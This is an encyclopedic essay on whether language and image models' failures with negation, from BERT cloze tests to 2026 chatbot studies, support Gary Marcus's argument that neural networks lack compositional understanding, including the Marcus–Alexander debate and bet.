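# Negation failures in language and image models as evidence against compositional understanding

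## Marcus's objection and the main reply

Negation is the use of words such as "not", "no" and "without" to deny what a sentence would otherwise assert. Some language models have mishandled it by completing "A robin is not a" with "bird", and some image generators have drawn an object that the user asked them to leave out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats such errors as a sign that neural networks, the learning systems behind nearly all current AI, do not reliably build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. The usual reply is that the errors are limited to particular models and that later models stop making them.

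### What "not" requires

The principle at issue is compositionality, which holds that the meanings of a complex expression's parts, and the way those parts combine, determine the meaning of the whole. *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know*, a 2022 essay by Marcus and the language researcher Elliot Murphy, uses the example "the cat is on the mat". Nobody has to memorise that sentence to understand it, and anyone who understands it can see that "the mat is on the cat" uses the same words to describe a different situation. Idioms are an exception. A reader can't work out from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket" that a farmer who kicked the bucket has probably died. Marcus and Murphy also grant that linguists still dispute how much of everyday speech is compositional.

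Systematicity is the ability to apply a known operation to any suitable new content. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) give the example that anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat".

The operation for "not" makes "not P" true exactly when P is false. With a noun, "not" picks out everything in the domain (the things under discussion) that the noun doesn't. If the domain contains a robin, a trout and a teapot, "bird" picks out the robin, and "not a bird" picks out the trout and the teapot. The rule isn't specific to birds, so someone who learned this morning what a quokka is already knows what would make "That is not a quokka" true.

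It is harder to identify the scope of negation, which is the part of a sentence whose meaning a negative word reverses. "Not all birds fly" and "no birds fly" differ in scope.

| | Every bird flies | Some fly, some do not | No bird flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All birds fly" | true | false | false |
| "Not all birds fly" | false | true | true |
| "No birds fly" | false | false | true |

In "not all birds fly", the scope of the negation is the whole claim that all birds fly. This is written ¬∀x(Bird(x) → Flies(x)), or "it is not the case that, for every x, if x is a bird then x flies", and one penguin is enough to make it true. In "no birds fly", the negation applies only to "flies", for each bird separately. This is written ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Flies(x)), and one robin is enough to make it false. A system that registered only birds, flying and some negative word could not tell the two sentences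 apart, although in the actual world (the middle column) the first is true and the second is false.

### Why negation is a sharp test

A language model learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model should put most of its probability on "be". A base model is a language model with only this training. It continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning trains a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, often with human feedback as well, and makes a chatbot such as ChatGPT usable. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in the early negation tests, is a slightly different kind of base model because it fills gaps anywhere in a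 sentence.

Training a model to predict words rewards it for learning which words occur together. "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" differ by one short, very common word. Both link robins with birds, but only the first is true. A system that relied on association alone would treat them nearly alike, while one that composed meanings would treat them as opposites. Other constructions also test composition, but less cleanly. Marcus has long used "horse rides astronaut", which swaps the roles in a familiar phrase, but a model may fail on it because the scene is bizarre. A room with no elephant in it is an ordinary scene, so strangeness wouldn't explain a model's failure to draw one.

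### How Marcus's argument developed

The general complaint is older than language models. As Millière and Buckner restate it, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either fail to capture systematicity or capture it by merely implementing a classical system of symbols and rules. Marcus traces his own version to his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*.

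Negation entered the argument later, at first as a separate point from compositionality. In 2021, Marcus and his regular co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, published *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, a reply to a Stanford report that had proposed the name "foundation models" for large pretrained networks. They cited Ettinger (2019), *What BERT is not*, as showing that BERT "has no understanding of the word not". This is stronger than Ettinger's own wording, that BERT shows "clear insensitivity to the contextual impacts of negation". Marcus and Davis then listed seven things that a general intelligence needs. The fourth is compositionality, which they illustrated with a woman who went up a mountain and came down with a diamond. They did not connect it to BERT's failure on negation.

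Marcus's criticisms about compositionality and negation came together in 2022, when he examined image generators. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) reported that OpenAI's image generator had trouble with both, again citing Ettinger. Later that year, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) made the link explicit by counting negation among eight grammatical phenomena "pertaining to compositionality". They concluded that the failures reflect a "qualitative difference" between human language processing and current AI, not just details of implementation. In February 2024, after users got images of elephants from prompts that had asked for none, Marcus wrote in *There Must be Some Misunderstanding*: "Compositionality remains a problem. So does negation." He added that scale had not solved either problem and would not.

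Negation has since become less prominent in Marcus's case. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Marcus, gave 26 prompts to OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high. It accepted, for example, "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine but makes no sense. They concluded that deep learning is "hitting a wall with respect to compositionality". None of the prompts tests negation as such, and they acknowledge having no human scores for comparison.

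Marcus's own texts name Ettinger as their source on negation. Other researchers independently found similar results. Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) used cloze tests, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence, and Truong and colleagues' *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) built on that paper and Ettinger's. Their findings support Marcus's objection but are not part of his case.

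Put together, the texts amount to roughly this argument:

1. To understand a sentence is, idioms aside, to compose its meaning from its parts and their arrangement.
2. A system that composes meanings can apply "not" to any suitable content and reverse the truth conditions each time, even for content it has never met in negated form.
3. Neural networks often respond to a negated sentence as they respond to the same sentence without the negation.
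4. The best explanation is that they follow associations between words and have no dependable operation corresponding to "not".
5. So these networks do not reliably compose meanings.
6. More data and larger networks improve the associations without supplying the operation, so scale alone will not cure the problem.

Premise 3 has to be tested by experiment, and it may be true of one model and false of another. Premise 6 is a forecast, which someone could reject even if they accepted all the earlier premises as a description of BERT. The first two premises are also disputed. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) questions whether language models should be judged by tests of rule-based compositionality, given how well they produce coherent language without hard-coded rules. The argument depends most on premise 4, because the same errors could have other causes.

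### Other explanations of a negation error

One possible explanation for the failures is that the training text holds too few negated sentences. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, calls negation a "notable example of compositionality". It describes an experiment in which researchers gave gap-filling models like BERT extra training on negated sentences, with the same word-prediction objective as before. The models became much less likely to predict a word that the context had negated, so the architecture can learn to react to "not". It is less clear what the models learned, because a model could pass by learning to avoid whatever word followed "not" earlier in the passage, which is itself an association.

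Another possibility is that the test measures word prediction rather than judgement. *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (2020) suggested that Ettinger's test may not reveal whether BERT can make logical deductions from negation. "A robin is not a" has many true completions, such as "trout" or "teapot", and no obvious best one. A base model's task is to predict what a writer would put there, not to judge whether the resulting sentence is true. Millière and Buckner make the general point using a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a system does on a task, and competence, which is the underlying ability. Poor performance does not necessarily mean a lack of competence. They add that a model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason.

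Yanaka and Yamamoto's results show how much the form of the question matters. They gave two small language models ten worked examples and then asked them to identify the scope of a negation in new sentences from a corpus of reviews. Qwen3-4B copied out the words in the scope correctly 76.0% of the time, but scored only 32.6% when asked for just the last word of the scope in the same sentences. A model that interpreted negation systematically should get similar scores on both tasks, so the gap counts against Qwen3-4B. It also shows how little a score from a single format can establish.

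A model might also compose the negated meaning correctly and then override it at a later stage. *NEGATE* (2026), a paper on video generation, cites psychological studies suggesting that people first activate the affirmative idea and then inhibit it. If a model works in a similar way, an error could come from weak inhibition even though the model had registered the "not" earlier.

Outputs alone cannot confirm or exclude this, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. Yanaka and Yamamoto extracted a "function vector", a list of numbers that summarises a task, from a model's internal activity on worked examples. They then inserted the vector while the model processed a new sentence with no examples. If the model then performs the task, it holds a reusable representation of that task. They used only items that the model had answered correctly with examples. The method reached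 about 90% accuracy in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B for picking out the negative word, but only between 0 and 50% for identifying its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. These models seem to represent which word negates far better than what it negates, which gives premise 4 some support. That support is modest because both models are very small by current standards and the scope answers often ran to several words, which may be hard for the method itself.

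### Alexander's reply and Marcus's answers

The best-known reply to Marcus, from the blogger Scott Alexander, rests on the track record and does not choose among these explanations. In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial and infers that the task needs true intelligence, and a year or two later a bigger model of the same kind does the task. Alexander then reran Marcus's old examples on a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is, and four and a half out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander argued that errors which disappear in the next model cannot be the evidence for Marcus's view of machine intelligence, but did not say that the view was wrong.

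None of those fifteen prompts was designed to test "not", so the argument applies to negation by analogy. The analogy had some early support. In May 2023, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't* said that the trouble with negation was "unlikely to change anytime soon", but a month later *Language models are not naysayers* noted a study in which ChatGPT understood negation much better than earlier models.

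Marcus replied within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, conceding that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up. But he argued that "the replicability of the general phenomena" matters, not that of the particular strings he and Davis had tried. Davis added the good methodological point that Alexander had rerun only the prompts the older model failed, so he could see improvement but not backsliding.

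In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander then disputed the inference that such errors show a missing ability. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, and the larger model reasoned better. Alexander argued that failures during this improvement are little evidence of where it will end. People also make these mistakes. A five-year-old who tried Marcus's questions scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody concludes that the child lacks some component that adults have. Alexander put the odds that scaling would be enough at close to even.

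A bet partly tested the dispute, though none of its five prompts contained a negation. Alexander had wagered $100 with a reader, Vitor, that by June 2025 an image model could handle at least three of the prompts, given ten attempts at each. The prompts described intricate scenes, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. In June 2022 the best model managed none, and that September outside evaluators credited Google's Imagen with one. By January 2024 the judges accepted two. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five on the first try in June 2025. He took this as support for the view that "real understanding" is matching deeper patterns, a difference of degree, but acknowledged that the same model failed on a still harder prompt.

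In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the win showed mastery of compositionality. He argued that prompts that have circulated for three years may have entered the training data, and that a company can patch any known failure without a general solution. He also gave new examples of failures from GPT-4o. One prompt asked for five characters on a stage, including a doctor carrying "a bicycle with no wheels", and GPT-4o drew the bicycle with one wheel. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because language models have inherent limits.

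Alexander has the stronger argument on contamination. He pointed out in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeds on fresh prompts of about the same difficulty, which memorised answers would not explain. That reply does not settle whether the models meet Marcus's other standard, reliability, which he had described a month earlier in *Image generation* as the difference between coaxing a system into the right picture and being able to count on it to interpret any given prompt. Reliability is a rate, so it can't be measured from five successes or from half a dozen failures that a determined critic found in under an hour. Measuring it for negation would take a large set of new sentences, each with and without the "not", run on successive generations of models.

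## Early tests in which language models ignored "not"

Most of the early evidence that neural networks respond to a negated sentence much as they do to the affirmative one comes from two 2019 studies. Both tested BERT, whose larger version has only 340 million parameters, and later chatbots handle simple negation far better. The results still matter for Marcus's argument because follow-up work has shown how much they depended on the model, its training and how the question was posed.

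### How a cloze test reads off probabilities

In a cloze test for people, psychologists show an unfinished sentence and record what share of the participants choose each word to finish it. BERT learned by filling gaps in text, so a tester only has to put the symbol for a hidden word after "A robin is a". The network computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

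P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v))

Here s(w) is the score of the word w in that context, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so if "bird" scores two points more than "tree", it is e² (about 7.4) times as probable.

Looking only at the top-ranked word, the simplest way to use these numbers, works badly for "A robin is not a", which has no single best ending. Ettinger therefore chose one true ending and one false ending and compared the probabilities BERT gave them. BERT could pass even if it ranked "tree" very low after "A robin is not a", as long as it ranked "bird" lower.

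### Ettinger's test of BERT

The main test had 72 items, which Ettinger generated from 18 subject nouns such as "robin" and "hammer". Each noun appeared in an affirmative and a negative sentence, each with a true and a false ending. Both the smaller and larger versions of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all 18 affirmative comparisons and none of the 18 negative ones.

BERT-large's five most probable words for the robin sentences were:

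| Rank | "A robin is a" | "A robin is not a" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird | robin |
| 2 | robin | bird |
| 3 | person | penguin |
| 4 | hunter | man |
| 5 | pigeon | fly |

Marcus and Davis simplify a little when they say that BERT predicts "exactly the same thing" with and without "not". Adding "not" swaps the top two words and replaces the other three with "penguin", "man" and "fly". These three make the negated sentence true, but the two words that BERT rated highest make it false.

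The results also show that BERT does not overlook short, common words in general. After "A hammer is a" its top words were "hammer", "tool" and "weapon", and after "A hammer is an" they were "object", "instrument" and "axe". BERT nearly always used "a" or "an" to narrow its predictions to words beginning with the right kind of sound. Word prediction directly rewards a model for learning this because "an" excludes most of the vocabulary, while "not" excludes very little.

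Eighteen sentence pairs are little evidence for a general claim. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) expanded them into two larger sets, one of 770 pairs made with a template and one of 750 made with the help of GPT-3. It measured how often a model's top word changed when "not" was added. BERT-large's top word changed on 33.3% of the original pairs, 40.3% of the GPT-3 pairs and 53.5% of the template pairs, so the small set may have understated BERT's reaction to negation. However, this measure counts any change, including a switch from "bird" to "robin" that leaves the negated sentence false.

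### The same pattern in the human brain

Ettinger took the nouns from an experiment on people. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed participants sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" a piece at a time and had them indicate whether each sentence was true. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp to study what is now called the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that fits its context badly.

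The response was stronger for false affirmative sentences, such as "A sparrow is a vehicle", but for negated sentences it was stronger when the sentence was true. After "A sparrow is not a", the true ending "vehicle" produced a larger response than the false ending "bird". The early response thus followed the mismatch between "sparrow" and "vehicle", regardless of whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people first understand the proposition that a sparrow is a vehicle and then process its denial.

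BERT's scores of 100% and 0% reproduce this early human pattern. Since people show it and can still use "not", the pattern alone cannot prove that a system has no operation for negation. The scores are still some evidence against BERT, because its probabilities are its final output and there is no later stage at which "not" could take effect. The N400 records a process that is still under way, and the participants went on to judge whether the whole sentence was true. However, Ettinger's test did not test BERT on this judgement.

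Later brain research complicated the comparison with humans. *Informative Use of Negation* cites several experiments in which "not" left the N400 unchanged and several others in which it had an effect because the context gave someone a reason to use it. Ettinger took a second set of sentences from one of the latter, by Nieuwland and Kuperberg. Some were things a person might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", while others were less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad".

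On the natural negated sentences, BERT-large gave the true ending the higher probability every time, and BERT-base did so 87.5% of the time. On the less natural ones, neither model ever did. The test used only 16 sentence frames, and the percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the perfect score probably rests on eight comparisons. Ettinger thought the models more likely succeeded because such statements were common in the training text than because the sentences were natural. BERT-large's other predictions support that caution. After "A fast food dinner on a first date isn't very", its top three words were "nice", "good" and "romantic", and all three were also among its top four without the negation.

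### Kassner and Schütze's negated facts

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze ran a much larger test. They made 42,867 negated sentences by inserting "not" or a similar word into the factual cloze questions in LAMA, an existing dataset. They then used two measures to compare each model's predictions for the original and negated versions.

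Top-answer overlap is the share of pairs for which the same word comes first in both versions. Rank correlation compares the whole ordering of the vocabulary. If d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated orderings, and −1 for an exact reversal. If only the top two of five words swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, the same swap leaves ρ almost exactly at 1, even though the model gives a different answer.

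The table has BERT-large's results on three parts of the collection: common-sense facts from the ConceptNet database, questions from the SQuAD reading test, and people's birthplaces.

| Facts | Negated sentences | Rank correlation | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2,996 | 0.886 | 31.3% |
| SQuAD questions | 305 | 0.865 | 41.9% |
| Places of birth | 2,937 | 0.883 | 20.1% |

A reviewer wondered whether any two similar questions would produce high correlations. Kassner and Schütze tested this with pairs such as "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in", which have different answers. For most kinds of fact, these correlations were significantly lower, so changing the name altered the predictions more than adding "not" did.

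The overlap figures fit less well with Quanta Magazine's description of the models as behaving as if words like "not" were invisible. If "not" were invisible to BERT, the two versions of a question would be the same input, and both measures would be 100%. But BERT-large's top answer changed in more than half of the pairs in each row, and its highest overlap on any part of the collection was 54.2%. The description fits ELMo, an older model, better, since one version kept the same top answer in 89.4% of pairs on the largest group of facts.

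Overlap is also an imperfect measure of error. If BERT names the wrong city as someone's birthplace, repeating that city after "was not born in" produces a true sentence. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, instead counted how often the top word made the negated sentence false. On the part of LAMA drawn from the database Wikidata, BERT-base's top word was the correct answer to 29.1% of the affirmative questions on average. After negation, that answer was wrong but still ranked first in 21.4%. On the SQuAD questions, the figures were 13.5% and 8.6%. Adding "not" removed roughly a quarter to a third of these answers, when it should have removed nearly all of them.

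Sometimes the effect even went the wrong way, as in the best-known example from Kassner and Schütze's paper. They report the logarithm of each probability p, and raising e to that power gives p back:

| Rank | "Birds can" | "Birds cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fly (−0.5, or 61%) | fly (−0.3, or 74%) |
| 2 | sing (−2.3, or 10%) | sing (−3.6, or 3%) |
| 3 | talk (−2.8, or 6%) | speak (−4.1, or 2%) |

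BERT-large gave "fly" a higher probability after "cannot" than after "can". It did better on other prompts, correctly completing "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari".

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly fill the gap with whatever word tends to occur near the subject. They also noted that a cloze question does not let a model abstain. BERT's probabilities were generally somewhat lower after a negation, but no single cut-off separated good answers to affirmative questions from bad answers to negated ones.

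### Whether the network or its training was at fault

Kassner and Schütze suspected that ordinary text contains too few negated sentences for a model to learn from. Kassner later told Quanta Magazine that people give the date they were born but don't list the dates they weren't. To test this, they trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". For 70% of the subjects, the training text contained every true sentence of both kinds. For the rest, it contained only the affirmative or only the negated ones, and the model had to infer the others, for example that a subject described as good was not bad.

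After training on word prediction, BERT had an accuracy of 0.9 on sentences it had seen and 0.2 on sentences it hadn't. (The paper's appendix gives the second figure as about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.) Balancing the text had not solved the problem. The researchers then trained the same network further on sentences labelled true or false, and it classified 100% of the unseen sentences correctly.

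If neural networks in general could not learn negation, BERT should have failed under both kinds of training. It failed under only one, and its design was the same in both, so the design cannot explain the difference. The result counts against word prediction as a way of learning negation, at least in a model this small. But it does not establish systematicity, because every subject and adjective in the test had already appeared in training.

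In a follow-up experiment, *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) used a larger artificial language in which, for example, "Jupiter is big" goes with "Jupiter is not small". BERT completed only 20.5% of the unseen facts correctly when the language had 1,000 attributes, but 91% when it had 125, presumably because it then saw each pair of opposites more often. They also added attributes that had no opposites. For 38% of these, BERT tended to predict the same attribute both with and without "not", which is a contradiction. They concluded that BERT can learn pairs of opposites from words that occur together but had not acquired a general concept of negation. This supports Marcus's diagnosis for this model and this kind of training, although the experiment did not test a larger model or more text.

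In their original paper, Kassner and Schütze wrote that "further architectural innovations in deep learning seem necessary". Their reason was that truth is all-or-nothing, whereas these networks represent similar sentences in similar ways. Such a network represents "Newton was born in 1641" and "Newton was born in 1642" almost identically, but at most one of them is true. Their true/false experiment gives some reason to doubt this conclusion, because BERT succeeded there without a new architecture. The 2020 follow-up was less committed to new architectures and named changes to the training text as an alternative.

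Hosseini and colleagues also kept the architecture and changed the training goal. They gave BERT a sentence followed by its negation, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ____", and penalised it for predicting "soul". The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability BERT assigns to the forbidden word. It is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A second training goal kept BERT's predictions for affirmative sentences close to its original ones.

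The average error on the negated LAMA questions fell from about 9% to 4%, while accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. BERT can't have improved just by avoiding a word from the previous sentence, because the LAMA questions have no previous sentence. The gains were uneven on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On negated items, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.5% on one small dataset but by less than two percentage points on two larger ones.

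### Prediction, judgement and context

Ettinger herself raised the objection that language models learn to predict words, not to judge truth. A false sentence can be a good prediction. Someone might write "Birds cannot fly" about ostriches, in a multiple-choice exam or as a sarcastic reply. A perfect predictor of human writing could encode the fact that birds fly and still assign "fly" a high probability after "Birds cannot", if people most often finish the sentence that way.

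The objection also weakens evidence in BERT's favour. If the model's predictions aren't judgements, then its perfect score on sentences like "A robin is a bird" doesn't show that it knows what a robin is. The objection also leaves open how much a good predictor *should* change its answer after "not". Ettinger's results can't settle that, because she scored the negated sentences by their truth and not by what people would write in the gap.

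In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) tried to remove the ambiguity by supplying a context. A typical item reads "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ____." Almost any activity fits except sailing, and excluding it requires no knowledge about the world. To make the test hard, they often used the model's own first guess about what Jessica likes to do as the forbidden verb. They compared the results with affirmative items in which Jessica tries to sail as often as possible.

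The best model was a version of RoBERTa-large with some extra training on Wikipedia sentences. RoBERTa, released in 2019, has essentially the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text. The version with extra training repeated the verb in about 8% of negated items and 52% of affirmative ones. Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that the earlier tests had underestimated such models, which had more trouble guessing the context of an isolated sentence than interpreting "not".

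They also tested whether the models were avoiding any verb that had followed a negative word, using items whose second sentence was about someone else: "Unlike Peter, Cleopatra does like to ____." The RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so they were not simply avoiding it. However, "unlike" is a strong hint. The comparison between negated and affirmative items had a similar weakness, because the two kinds differed in several words besides "not".

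Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, corrected this. They started from items like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____" and kept only those for which the model repeated the verb. Then they negated one or both sentences, or added "very" as a control, and measured how often the repetition stopped. It should stop when only one sentence is negated, and mostly continue when both are negated or "very" is added.

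| Change to the item | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence negated | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| Second sentence negated | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| Both sentences negated | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "Very" added | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

BERT-base did badly even with a clear context, so the ambiguity of isolated sentences cannot explain all the earlier findings. "Very" changed its predictions more than "not" did. In BERT-large, "very" had nearly the same effect as a negation in the second sentence, which undercuts its apparently better results. Only RoBERTa-large, which has a design like BERT's and was trained on word prediction alone, showed roughly the right pattern. It still repeated the excluded verb in 17% of items when the first sentence was negated and 35% when the second was, which is too often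 for a dependable grasp of "not".

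## Whether scale and instruction tuning remove the errors

BERT is tiny by current standards, so its failures don't show whether larger or instruction-tuned models handle "not" better. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong and colleagues compared base models of increasing size, up to GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), and also tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

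### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

On cloze tests, the larger models did worse. A typical item was "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", with a list of wrong endings such as "painkiller" and "drug". The error score takes the total probability a model gives its top few words and measures the share that falls on the listed wrong endings. If the top two words are "drug" at 30% and "fruit" at 10%, the error is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The score was 8.3% for GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, and 17.2% for GPT-3. Instruction tuning made the error slightly worse, at 19.5% for InstructGPT.

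The result was different for natural language inference. The last column shows InstructGPT's accuracy when the prompt also included a note that the question required reasoning about negation.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-neg | 33% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| MNLI-neg | 33% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| RTE-neg | 50% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
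| NaN-NLI | 33% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| MoNLI | 50% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

MoNLI, the exception, tests how negation interacts with categories. In one item, the model must judge whether "The man does not own a dog" implies "The man does not own a mammal". It does not, because a man without a dog may still own a cat. Owning a dog implies owning a mammal, but negation reverses the inference, so owning no mammal implies owning no dog. A model that ignored both "nots" would wrongly judge that the first sentence implies the second.

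The test has only 200 items, so InstructGPT got 14 fewer right than GPT-3, and both scored close to chance. The reminder's effect is more informative because it lowered accuracy to well below chance. Truong and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT had learned that a dog is an animal and wrongly applied the ordinary inference to the negated sentences. ChatGPT made the same mistake when they asked it to explain an answer.

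They concluded that instruction tuning matters much more than size, partly because they judged FLAN-T5-XXL, a tuned model about one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, to be better than GPT-3 on most of the inference tests. Their figures show it ahead on only two of the five, and it had the reminder while GPT-3 did not. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on InstructGPT, and they warned that InstructGPT's tuning data might have included similar exercises. They also warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT had done well in a small trial.

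### Why accuracy can fall as models grow

Negation QA, a set of negated multiple-choice questions, was a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of Google's base model PaLM on it. The largest was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest.

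| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| With one solved example | 53.7% | 54.7% | 32.7% | 61.7% |
| With one example solved step by step | 53.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 89.0% |

In the first row, accuracy drops at 62 billion parameters and then partly recovers, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Wei and colleagues speculated that the task contains an easier "distractor task", answering the question as if the negation were absent. On this account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task, which gives wrong answers, and the largest begin to do the real one.

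A little algebra shows why such a curve is hard to interpret. Suppose a model knows the answer to the question without the negation with probability k, and otherwise guesses between two options. If it applies the "not" in a share n of the cases where it knows the answer, then

accuracy = kn + (1 − k)/2

When a model applies the negation less than half the time (n < 0.5), learning more facts lowers its accuracy, even if it handles "not" exactly as before. For instance, if the 62-billion-parameter model knew 80% of the answers, its 29.0% accuracy would mean that it applied the negation about 24% of the time. Differences in factual knowledge also affect the cloze results. A small model that never learned what ibuprofen is would be unlikely to put "painkiller" in the gap, so its low error rate may reflect ignorance rather than sensitivity to "isn't".

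The last row of the table matters more for Marcus's argument. One worked example raised the largest PaLM's score from 40.0% to 89.0% without changing its parameters. Most of that gain came from the written-out reasoning, since the same example without the steps gave only 61.7%. The network could apply "not" to these questions but usually didn't when it had to answer at once. The reasoning did nothing for the two smallest models, so size mattered too. This counts against premise 6, that scale improves associations without supplying the operation. But Wei and colleagues acknowledged that most users do not supply worked examples, and an ability that appears only with the right prompt is not as reliable as Marcus requires.

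A recovery at one model size does not guarantee further improvement at the next. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on the Inverse Scaling Prize, reported a different task on which performance rose with size and then fell.

### What current models do with a negated question

In an early study of chatbots, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave logically consistent answers, including when a sentence was replaced by its negation. Both models seemed to understand language better than earlier ones but were still often inconsistent. Jang and Lukasiewicz thought that neither better prompts nor larger models were likely to solve the problem fully.

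Results from 2026 partly support them. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 350 logic problems, each worded in different ways. GPT-5.4 was consistent across wordings on 86.6% of the problems but only 50% of those with nested negation, where one negation falls inside another. Explicit reasoning helped mainly on nested negation and on fallacies involving "if". *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested a rule from logic programming under which "not P" counts as true if nothing proves P. Models below the frontier still had trouble following the rule when told to use it.

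The largest recent test, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), is simpler. It uses 105,048 pairs of questions, made by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to items from six existing datasets. It measures the answer change rate, which is the share of a model's correct answers to the original questions that change when the question is negated. The rate was 48.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In the remaining cases, the models gave the same answer to the negated question, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?"

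All eight models in the study had been instruction-tuned, so tuning has not removed this error. Size did help within Google's Gemma 3 family, where the rate rose from 39.1% at 4 billion parameters to 47.4% at 12 billion and 62.6% at 27 billion. The comparison is slightly uneven because each model's rate covers only the questions it had answered correctly.

The six open models also tended to repeat an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied. If a model used its knowledge of the original answer to work out what to exclude, higher confidence should have made it repeat that answer less often.

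### Whether the questions are fair

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, because "Paris" and "a teapot" are both correct answers and few people would need to know either. Someone who received it in a message might assume a typo and reply "Madrid", and a chatbot trained to be helpful might do the same.

Yoon and colleagues checked their questions for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation, and discarded about 17% of them. But they told the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, not to reject a question for being unnatural. People checked samples of the questions and of one model's answers, but the study has no human scores on the negated questions, so it cannot show how often a person would also say "Madrid". Still, a typing error is a poor explanation for a model giving the same answer to "What is by no means the capital of India?" as to the question without the negation.

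The study also doesn't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned step by step before answering, which matters given the PaLM results. If they didn't, the rates measure their immediate responses and may understate what the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

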